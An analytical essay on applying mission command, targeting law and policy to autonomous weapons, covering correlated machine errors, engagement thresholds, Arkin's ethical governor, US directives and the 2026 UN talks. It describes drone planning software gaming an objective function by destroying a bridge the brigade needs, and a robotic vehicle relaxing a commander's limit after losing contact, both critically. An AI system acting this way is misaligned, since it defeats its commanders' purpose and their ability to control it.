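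Mutual trust fails on both assessments, because a machine can't trust anyone. That may matter less than it sounds, since a lieutenant needs to trust his colonel because acting without orders could end his career if it goes wrong, and a machine has no career. The commander's trust in the machine is harder to replace. McCallum argues that officers can trust soldiers they have never met because those soldiers have met recruiting standards, completed training and been tested regularly, and he wants similar governance for machines. His model is military aviation, in which engineers certify the aircraft and a separate system certifies the crew. A machine that keeps learning needs both kinds of certification. Someone needs the authority to approve its training data, and it has to qualify again after it learns something new.

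Experience can build trust too, though that trust may be misplaced. Michael cites Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider's survey of American troops who direct air strikes. The respondents considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those who had worked with drones more were more likely to prefer them. Familiarity may have corrected a prejudice, but the finding fits equally well with people getting used to a risk. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robotic supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with him, when a quirk in its reward function makes it favour the most familiar radio beacon.

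Bunker allowed that a machine can share the logic of a plan but not its moral side. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can share understanding with people because it can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and its goal. Their own review of the research weakens this claim. Existing studies measure only how well people understand the machine, mostly with questionnaires, and researchers have not agreed on what the machine's own understanding would consist of or how to measure it. The claim is therefore a design aim that a test could one day support or refute.

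Intent and mission orders belong together because intent supplies the purpose and mission orders supply the result to achieve. Machines are good at working out how to achieve a stated result. Route-planning software, for example, needs only a destination and works out the turns itself, as a subordinate would under mission orders. Stating the result is the difficult part. Bunker thought machines could manage intent, orders and initiative where a problem is mathematically well defined, but would fall well behind people as the battlefield became more complex.

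Disciplined initiative requires more than choosing among permitted actions. Australian doctrine makes it a duty, and a subordinate can fulfil that duty only by noticing that the plan no longer serves its purpose. Software can detect a blocked road if it has a rule for blocked roads, but it's much less clear how it would detect that the enemy has already left and the attack has become pointless.

Both assessments conclude that machines can accept risk, since software can calculate the likely results of each option. This seems too generous, because accepting a risk means answering for what happens, and a machine has nothing to lose. It can only apply a limit that somebody else has accepted. Michael leaves risk acceptance with the commander, but expects that with fewer of the commander's own soldiers in danger, discussions of risk will turn to escalation and the danger to civilians.

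### Why an intent is not an objective function

An *objective function* is a formula that gives every outcome a score, so that software can choose the plan with the best expected score. A commander's intent loses much of its meaning when it is turned into such a formula.

Take this order: "Stop enemy vehicles from crossing the bridge before 0600. The brigade will attack south at dawn." Any lieutenant would gather that the brigade needs the bridge. Now suppose a staff gives the task to a group of armed drones. Their developer has written a formula that deducts 1 point for each enemy vehicle that crosses and 0.1 for each munition used. Twelve vehicles are on their way, and a munition stops its target 80 per cent of the time. If the drones attack each vehicle once, 2.4 vehicles get across on average, and the expected score is

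−2.4 − (12 × 0.1) = −3.6

Destroying the bridge takes, say, four munitions and stops all twelve vehicles, for a score of −0.4. The software chooses this plan, which satisfies the order as written but leaves the brigade stuck on the north bank at dawn.

The developer can add a heavy penalty for damaging the bridge, but the highest-scoring plan may then be to wreck the first few lorries on the approach road, where they block the enemy and later the brigade as well. The developer then has to add a penalty for blocking the road, and more penalties as other problems appear. Each correction adds something the lieutenant already knew. A subordinate fills gaps in an officer's order by thinking about its purpose, whereas the software gives zero weight to anything the developer leaves out, so losing it does not lower a plan's score.

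Scoring the drones directly on the purpose, for example on whether the brigade is across the river by 0800, doesn't solve this. The drones have little ability to predict that result, because it depends on thousands of people and on an enemy who will react. Crossing the river is also only a means to something else. Designers therefore have to choose between the purpose itself and a measure the machine can calculate.

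People also pursue a measure at the expense of its purpose. When American commanders in Vietnam judged units by body counts, some units inflated their counts. But an officer who games a measure usually knows it, and colleagues can object. Planning software based on a language model might well take the order's second sentence into account and spare the bridge. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably it would do so.

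### One mistake a hundred times over

Suppose a force has 100 units, and each has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging a situation. On average, two units will get it wrong. If their errors are independent, as they would roughly be among soldiers who think for themselves, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) is

√(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4

The chance that nobody gets it wrong is about 13 per cent, and the chance of five or more errors is about 5 per cent. More than ten errors would happen less than once in 100,000 tries.

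If the units are identical machines with identical information, there is a 98 per cent chance that none errs and a 2 per cent chance that all 100 do. The average is still two errors, but the standard deviation is 14. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the difference, because testing one copy in many situations gives the same 2 per cent error rate in both cases. If the force fights 50 times, each time in a new situation, the chance that it fails completely at least once is 64 per cent.

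Actual machines lie in between, since two cameras rarely see exactly the same picture. If *n* is the number of units, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between any two units' errors, the variance is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

In a force of 100 units, a correlation of only 0.1 between errors raises the standard deviation of the failed share from 1.4 per cent to 4.6 per cent. It also removes much of the benefit of a larger force. Increasing the force to 10,000 units cuts the standard deviation to 0.14 per cent if errors are independent, but only to 4.4 per cent if the correlation is 0.1.

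This weakens the usual reasons for *mass*, the concentration of force at one point. Adding soldiers increases firepower and also makes the result more dependable, because individual mistakes average out. Adding copies of one machine increases firepower too, but it does not reduce the chance that they all fail together. If a mission needs 60 working units, sending 200 identical machines instead of 100 leaves that chance at 2 per cent.

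For *reserves* the difference is larger. A commander holds troops back so that something is left if the first attack fails. If 70 machines fail because the enemy has painted its vehicles in a new pattern, the 30 identical ones in reserve will fail for the same reason. A different kind of machine would be more useful in reserve, even if it failed more often. If the first kind has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the second has a 10 per cent chance, and their errors are independent, the chance that both groups fail is 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for identical machines. Independence is hard to get, though, because two companies that train software on similar pictures may well produce similar mistakes.

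*Dispersion* protects troops because one shell can't hit people a kilometre apart, and it protects machines from shells equally well. It doesn't protect them from a fault in shared software, except where spreading them out gives them different light, weather or angles of view. An enemy who finds the fault can also recreate the conditions that trigger it.

Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. Panic spreads, and officers who attended the same staff college may share a blind spot. Identical machines have an advantage when a single mistake would be disastrous, as on a tense border where one shot could start a war. The chance of at least one error is 2 per cent for the identical force and 87 per cent for the independent one. Independence is worth more in battles, where a force can absorb a few errors but not a hundred.

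Shared software also allows a correction to reach the whole fleet far faster than an army could retrain its soldiers, but a faulty update can spread just as quickly. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the retired US general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan. A sensible commander would test each update on part of the fleet first and keep some machines on the older version.

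### Machines that can afford to wait

Some guidance may suit machines better than people. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who designed software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, argued in the late 2000s that an expendable machine does not need to shoot first. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is about to attack may die by waiting, whereas a robot can wait or move closer for a better look, and at worst the robot is lost.

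Replacing soldiers with a machine can greatly raise the threshold for firing, which the previous section gave as *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose a car carrying either a bomber or a family of four speeds towards a checkpoint where four soldiers stand. If the soldiers hold fire and the car carries a bomber, all four soldiers die. A commander who values the soldiers and the family equally has *B* = *C*, so the soldiers should fire only if the probability of a bomb is above 50 per cent. If a machine that the commander values at a thousandth of *C* takes their place, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent, which makes families in cars much safer.

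Another advantage of machines, whatever their price, is that fear doesn't distort their estimates, though these can still be badly wrong for other reasons. Frightened soldiers may fire when the probability is 20 per cent because they believe it is 60.

If the machine is in front of a barracks where 40 soldiers are asleep, *B* is ten times *C* and the threshold falls to 9 per cent, because the soldiers are not expendable even though the machine still is. Arkin's argument is therefore weak for air defence, for any other weapon whose job is to protect people, and for a robot carrying a wounded soldier.

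The threshold for an expensive machine is intermediate. If an army has only six of an armed vehicle, and losing one counts as a quarter of *C*, the threshold is 80 per cent. A cheap machine can also be valuable if it contains secrets. An enemy who captures one copy can look for mistakes that all the others will make, so the owner may instruct each machine to defend itself.

The munition above the road is a special case because it will be lost whether or not it attacks, so there is no reason to protect it. Its operators may be tempted to use it on something before the battery runs out. That is reasonable when the object, if not a real target, can only be a decoy. A low battery doesn't make the ambulance a better target, because *C* for an ambulance doesn't change during the flight.

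Because machines are expendable, an army can have them wait for more certainty before acting, but someone still has to set that higher threshold. An army that bought machines to react faster than its enemy may prefer not to set it.

### Subordinates, programs or munitions

Proposals for new doctrine differ in how they regard the machine. Some writers, including Michael, want to treat it as a kind of subordinate. He calls mission command a wise approach for autonomous weapons, a conclusion he reached through scenario planning. He imagined one future with few limits on such weapons and another in which the United States keeps them on a "tether". His principles mostly guide the human commander, who decides how much freedom to give the weapon. His advice is sound, but it doesn't show that the weapon can follow a commander's intent.

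Armies have a practical reason to prefer this route, since their officers already know it. According to *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*, a US Army research programme aims to bring robots into the cycle of "intent, trust and understanding" so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating them. Believing that soldiers' beliefs about machines would influence the outcome as much as the technology would, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian officers for *From Tools to Teammates*.

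Hepworth and colleagues make the fullest case for the subordinate view. The usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons is for *meaningful human control*, which they define as supervision by an operator who can see what the system is doing and step in. They object that this fails when the enemy jams the communications link, and that it gives up the speed for which armies buy such machines. They instead propose *meaningful human command*, in which a person sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine selects its actions within them. The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who modelled her version on the directives patients write in case they later can't speak for themselves.

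Their evidence is a story about a robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one with moderate risk, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after learning of it.

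The story explains the idea well, but it can't support the row of "yes" verdicts in the table. The vehicle understands the order because the story was written that way, so its success reflects the writers' hopes. The ending is also troubling if the vehicle is a weapon. The vehicle relaxes a limit because it has lost contact, and an enemy with a jammer can cut contact whenever it likes. A longer drive to hospital takes a few extra minutes, but an attack outside the permitted area, justified by the same reasoning, could kill people the limit was meant to protect.

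They also hold that responsibility can rest with the whole team of people and machines, as it does in a military unit. This addresses the objection that no human decision lies behind a machine's attack, but it could make it harder to say which person should answer for a particular mistake.

Petraeus and Flanagan want new doctrine organised around what they call the command-design problem. They expect machines to fight in formations as large as a battalion, and want commanders to shift their effort from controlling systems in battle to programming them beforehand. A commander would set boundaries, time limits and criteria for breaking off, and would specify what the machines may do, what they may not do, and how they should act in conditions nobody anticipated. In their example, the machines may attack armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor but need human confirmation within 500 metres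 of a hospital or school.

This is closer to what software needs than a statement of intent, but even a careful rule can easily leave something out. The ambulance on the munition's road may be an armoured vehicle moving in a defined corridor, several kilometres from any hospital. In practice, a rule for unanticipated conditions has to be simple, such as an instruction to hold fire or fly home, because its writer doesn't know what those conditions will be.

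Petraeus and Flanagan predict that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but by their own account drones with AI-assisted targeting number in the thousands, among millions that people still fly by remote control. They have stronger evidence for their complaint that institutions are slow. NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, and they found no American joint doctrine for autonomous formations and no command assigned to write one. Inside Government Contracts reports that soon afterwards, in April 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Congress that the department would shortly announce a command for autonomous warfare, and that the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group. In May, Petraeus and Flanagan replied with a warning that buying hardware without developing doctrine leads to waste, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal.

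The remaining option is to treat the machine as a munition. If Bunker is right that mission command works only between people, a commander should fire an autonomous weapon rather than brief it. Artillery officers rely on knowing how far shells scatter, not on trust or shared intent, and they keep shells away from places where that scatter would kill the wrong people. A commander would similarly give the loitering munition an area, a time limit and a list of targets, and would know its measured error rate in that day's conditions. The person who launches it would answer for the result, as with any other weapon.

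These limits work best where they can be tight. An anti-ship missile over an empty stretch of sea needs little judgement, but on a road with changing traffic, limits that were safe at launch may not stay safe. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the software needs limits as well as the drones it directs.

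In routine conditions, the three approaches would give the munition much the same instructions. They differ when it reaches a limit and has no one to ask. A machine subordinate would reason from the commander's purpose and might decide that the commander would accept a lower threshold now that the battery is nearly empty. A munition with fixed limits would let the vehicle go, and a formation under command design would do whatever its commander had chosen for that case. The subordinate's flexibility could save a mission that fixed limits would lose, but nobody has shown that a machine can reason reliably from a commander's purpose, and an enemy can deliberately cut the link. Until someone does show it, limits that stay in force without a link are the safer choice for a weapon, even though some troop carriers will get away.

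## What law, policy and official doctrine say about doubt

The law of war already requires armies to spare some lawful targets when they can't be sure the targets are lawful. The main treaty on the conduct of fighting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, which has more than 170 member states. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Article 52(3) extends the presumption to objects, but only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If soldiers can't tell whether the enemy has put a command post in a school, they must presume that it hasn't.

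### The rule of doubt and its limits

Article 52(3) gives little protection to the vehicle on the munition's road, because a boxy tracked vehicle isn't normally a civilian object. An armoured ambulance usually belongs to an army and is protected by separate rules on medical transport. Doubt about whether the vehicle is an ambulance therefore falls under Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and isn't specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't lawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

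This standard is stricter than decision theory, which justifies a second look only if the expected gain outweighs the disadvantages. A munition with six minutes of battery can feasibly circle round and photograph the vehicle from the side, so whoever programmed it should have made it do so, even if they put little value on the extra certainty.

Not every state accepts the presumption as the protocol words it. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and after the 1991 Gulf War it objected that Article 52(3) shifts the burden of finding out how a building is used from the defender, who already knows, to the attacker. For years the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, included the presumption. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected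 unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain and France ratified the protocol but attached statements about Article 50(1). Britain applies that article's presumption only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and neither state accepts that it overrides a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

None of these texts expresses the permitted level of doubt as a percentage. They were written for people, who rarely put a number on their doubts, and one number would hardly suit both an attack on a building that may be a school and the defence of a ship against an approaching missile. The test is whether a commander judged reasonably and in good faith on the information available at the time. An honest mistake made with due care is not a violation, so a court can decide a case without saying how many such mistakes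 are too many.

Software can't apply a word like "reasonable", so the engagement threshold described earlier becomes someone's own interpretation of "doubt". The British and French statements complicate that interpretation by making the presumption yield to the safety of troops. In the threshold formula, the benefit *B* rises when holding fire would endanger one's own side. The presumption as written excludes *B*, but the British and French reading allows it to count. Two allies could therefore load different thresholds into the same munition, and each could defend its choice by its own understanding of the treaty.

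### Hours after the last check

A gunner usually makes the last check shortly before the shell lands. A loitering munition may strike hours or even days after anyone last checked the situation, as Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It may find one in an open field during a battle, where there will probably be no civilians nearby, or one driving through a town. The commander has to judge the likely harm to civilians at launch, without knowing which it will be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, similarly warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or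 what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

Article 57's duty to cancel an attack is especially hard to apply when nobody is watching the weapon. Trumbull holds that the duties bind people, who can't delegate them to a machine, but without a person watching, nothing can "become apparent" to anyone. The commander's judgement at launch then has to stay valid for the whole flight, and it gets less reliable by the hour. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that refugees will start using a road that was empty at launch. The chance that they have done so is 11 per cent after six hours and 38 per cent after 24. A shorter time limit reduces this risk without better recognition software.

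The kind of target matters too. A tank remains a military objective wherever it goes, but a bridge or phone tower is one only while it helps the enemy's war effort. As Trumbull notes, long-range missiles have a milder version of the problem, and the law has never banned them for it.

Many duties in the law of war assume that a commander can foresee what a weapon will do, and *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) describes how the weapon's own software can make that difficult. More complicated tasks and settings push developers towards models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The paper concludes that using a fully opaque model could break the law, even though no rule forbids opacity as such. It also mentions designers who add randomness so that an enemy can't exploit a pattern, which game theory recommends as a defence against deception. Choosing a random route within the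 permitted area seems harmless because every route is acceptable, but a random threshold for attacking would leave the commander unable to say how much doubt would still permit an attack.

### What a developer can write as a rule

Several limits are easy to turn into code, though each leaves something out.

| Matter | What a developer can write | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Coordinates the weapon must stay within | Civilians who enter after launch; false position signals |
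| Time | An hour after which it must not attack | Changes before that hour |
| Target class | A list of labels with a minimum score for each | Other objects that look like a listed class |
| Number of engagements | A counter that stops further attacks | Whether the earlier attacks hit the right things |
| Proportionality | A ceiling on the estimated number of bystanders | How much the target matters at that moment |
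| Surrender | A few signals, such as a white flag | Other ways of giving up; faked surrenders |
| Hostile intent | A pattern of movement, such as a fast approach | Innocent reasons for the same movement |

An attack counter limits the damage from other software errors, since a weapon that may attack once can make only one mistaken attack. But a hundred such weapons with the same software can each make the same mistake. A counter for the whole group works only while the weapons can communicate.

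Trumbull's Lieber Institute essay shows how much limits on area and time can reduce the harm from misidentification. His imaginary weapon recognises 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten of each, about one attack in 11 would hit a bus. With 100 buses, about half would. Trumbull suggests flying the weapon at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where they park. He would also fit a smaller warhead in towns. These measures change how often the weapon encounters buses (the base rate in the theory) and how much harm a mistake does (*C*), while the recogniser's accuracy stays the same.

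But the remedy relies on a peacetime timetable. In a war, families may flee in school buses at night, and the schools may be closed or full of displaced people. Whoever sets the limits needs recent local knowledge, which may not be available behind enemy lines.

Proportionality is hard to code for a different reason. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate how many people are standing near a vehicle, but it has much less information about the advantage of destroying it. Hitting a troop carrier that is leading an assault on a bridge brings a greater advantage than hitting the same carrier with a broken track, and judging the difference takes information about the wider battle that the munition doesn't have. A staff can avoid the comparison by ruling out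 any attack with bystanders near the target, but this also rules out some attacks that would have been lawful.

Under Article 41, attackers must spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating such rules. Limiting the weapons to vehicle targets only partly reduces this risk, because a crew can surrender while still inside.

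In rules of engagement, hostile intent means that someone is about to attack. Developers of autonomous weapons can only describe behaviour that often goes with it. Crews of American ships with the Aegis air-defence system write such conditions in advance, in what the navy calls doctrine statements. Speed and course reveal a good deal about an object in the air, because few civilians fly straight at a warship. They reveal less about a car driving fast towards a checkpoint, which could be carrying a bomber, a bad driver or a woman in labour.

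### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to turn the law of war into software is Ronald Arkin's *ethical governor*, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapon. When the control software proposes a shot, the governor can permit, change or block it, but it never proposes an attack itself.

The governor holds two lists. One contains prohibitions, mostly from the law of war, such as a ban on firing at a hospital. The other contains obligations from the mission and the rules of engagement, such as an order to engage armoured vehicles in a given zone. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If both lists were empty, the robot would hold fire. A further module then estimates collateral damage and searches the available weapons, aim points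 and firing positions for a combination that accomplishes the task with acceptable harm. If it finds none, the robot doesn't shoot.

Arkin's design has three other parts besides the governor. One builds the same restrictions into the robot's individual behaviours, so that the robot rarely proposes an unlawful shot. An "ethical adaptor" raises a number, which Arkin called guilt, after an attack that does more damage than the software predicted. As the number passes set levels, the robot loses the use of one class of weapon after another. A "responsibility advisor" requires a named person to accept responsibility before the mission and records any decision to override the governor. Arkin and his colleagues ran a prototype in simulation, which tests the logic more than the robot's ability to see.

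Most critics have focused on perception. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no sensor could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, and that nobody has a measure for proportionality. The governor checks only the label that the recogniser gives a target. If the recogniser has labelled an ambulance a troop carrier, even a flawless governor will find no prohibition and allow the attack. A governor with an independent sensor that caught nine out of ten such mistakes would cut wrongful attacks by 90 per cent, but one that relies on the recogniser's output catches none of them.

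The collateral damage module has the difficulty with proportionality already described, because someone has to assign each target a value before launch. The guilt mechanism can't protect the first victims, because it responds only after harm has occurred. It also requires the robot to detect that harm, which a munition that destroys itself on impact can't do. The governor is called "ethical", but it only applies judgments its programmers have already made.

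Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually break the law less often than frightened or vengeful soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. That standard is fair but hard to apply, because it requires error rates for robots and soldiers in the same conditions. One clear merit of his design is that a separate part that can only block actions is easier to inspect than a single program that both plans and restrains itself.

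### The American directive

American policy leaves most of these choices to commanders and reviewers. In November 2012 the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the source of the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time that the directive's stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive listed human error, lost communications, coding errors and cyber attacks among the causes of such failures.

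The January 2023 version still requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Trumbull reads it to mean that a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, hour and target class before launch and then never intervening. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, called it "not a major policy change" and said that it prohibits no particular weapon. Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, agreed that little had changed in substance, but found the new text clearer about which systems need closer scrutiny. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the update an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security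 risks.

The directive is more exact about testing. Weapons must work as intended in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must also complete attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

This break-off rule is probably the closest thing in American policy to a rule of doubt for machines. When the radio link is dead, no operator can be consulted, so a weapon that has exceeded its limits has to stop. But the rule covers time and place, not uncertainty about what the target is, so a munition that misidentifies an ambulance within the permitted area and time hasn't exceeded any limit. The directive also sets no maximum error rate, which leaves reviewers to decide case by case how often a weapon may be wrong. The requirement to test against adaptive opponents addresses the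 weakness of test ranges where nobody tries to fool the sensor, although testers can only try the tricks they think of.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The American armed forces also have a joint doctrine on targeting, which sets out how they choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition isn't classified, but the public has only the 2018 version. Outsiders know about the new one only through a Bloomberg report, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried.

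A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's systems as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a move towards systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which would put the person on the loop. It adds that faster wars and the enemy's own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. An appendix on earlier attempts at automation says that automation is no replacement for human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tool they use. The edition also has new material on reducing civilian harm, approved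 weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

These passages conflict in practice, because oversight takes time and the argument for complete autonomy is that there won't be time for it. They don't strictly contradict each other, since one is a forecast about future weapons and the other a warning about present ones. An officer who reads both learns that over-reliance is dangerous but not how to recognise it. Neither passage gives, for example, an error rate above which a person must check the output.

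One of the doctrine's more hopeful claims is that AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. The comparison adds little if the platforms use the same recognition software, just as repeated looks through one camera add little.

Asked about the new edition, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is the Pentagon's account of current practice, but its own doctrine forecasts that the practice may have to change.

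### A deadline and a dispute

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. Meanwhile, the Pentagon announced the command for autonomous warfare that Hegseth had promised in April. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

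The rewrite is relevant to a dispute that began earlier in the year, after the Pentagon decided to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions. By the start of October, C4ISRNET was reporting that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

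According to Bloomberg's summary, Anthropic holds that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon officially states that a human is always in the loop, so the two positions differ little on current practice.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about who decides when that practice may change. Anthropic wanted the limit in the contract, where the Pentagon couldn't lift it alone. Under "any lawful use", the only limits are those in the law and the department's own policy, and neither contains a figure for reliability. A weapon could pass every legal test and still be wrong more often than its supplier thinks acceptable. The Pentagon can reply that an elected government, not a company, should set the rules for the armed forces. That is a strong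 argument about authority, but it has no bearing on how reliable the models are. Neither side's statement in the Bloomberg report includes an error rate.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument.

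The CCW GGE on LAWS has found it hard to settle its wording on predictability. The 18 December version of its *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. In January 2026, some participants complained that language on predictability, reliability and traceability was no longer in the text, according to the *CCW Report* from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

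By July such language was in the draft. The ICRC working paper describes a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and requirements that they be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Developers would have to test them in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that people set off or that target people, and to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but negotiators removed it.

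The argument for this second rule is that a target's status can change between launch and attack. A civilian bus that soldiers borrow in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon, while a tank's status doesn't change. The rule would therefore help when information goes out of date. It would help less with the munition above the road, because the troop carrier is military by nature and the difficulty is telling it from an ambulance.

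The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the other member states a week later, in a session recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report contains a definition of the weapons, prohibitions based on existing law, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. He explained that the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances.

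Delegates disagreed about how much had survived. Italy welcomed concrete measures for human judgement and control, though it noted that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on the same subject. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France was more satisfied but still listed open questions, including the technical requirements for tests and whether a weapon may alter its own mission limits. The elements have little legal force. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

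In the same session, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its own form. The United States praised the agreement on control and human judgement. It asked for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria replied in effect that more discussion would settle nothing and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

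The decision fell to the review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relying on Reuters, reports that about 100 states favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

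*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the fullest account of the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold was plainly disappointed and relied partly on what delegates told him, but news reports and UN officials confirm the outcome.

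The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

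Such a majority could write a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold urges, and countries have banned landmines and cluster munitions that way. The majority would not need consensus, so it could restore the wording on predictability and human control that the expert group dropped or weakened. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September against leaving the convention, because it brings together states with very different security interests. A separate treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States seem unlikely to join.

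## Laboratory tests of target recognition and of the people who check it

Official texts set no maximum error rate for autonomous weapons. Laboratories can measure error rates, at least on the pictures they have. They can also check whether the software is right 70 per cent of the time when it gives a score of 70 per cent. Every threshold in the munition's software depends on scores matching accuracy in this way.

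### Where a confidence score comes from

A recognition network ends with one raw number for each class on its list. A higher number means a closer match with what the network learned about that class. A formula called *softmax* turns the raw numbers *z* into scores:

score of class *i* = e^*z*(*i*) ÷ sum of e^*z*(*j*) over all classes *j*

If the vehicle on the road gets 2.0 for "troop carrier" and 1.15 for "ambulance", the scores are 70 and 30 per cent.

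These scores are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but softmax would produce that result from any numbers, including those for a picture of a cow. Training also tends to push the scores too high, because it keeps adjusting the network to raise the score of the right class even after the network labels nearly every training picture correctly. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) states that a low calibration error, not the use of softmax, justifies reading the scores as probabilities.

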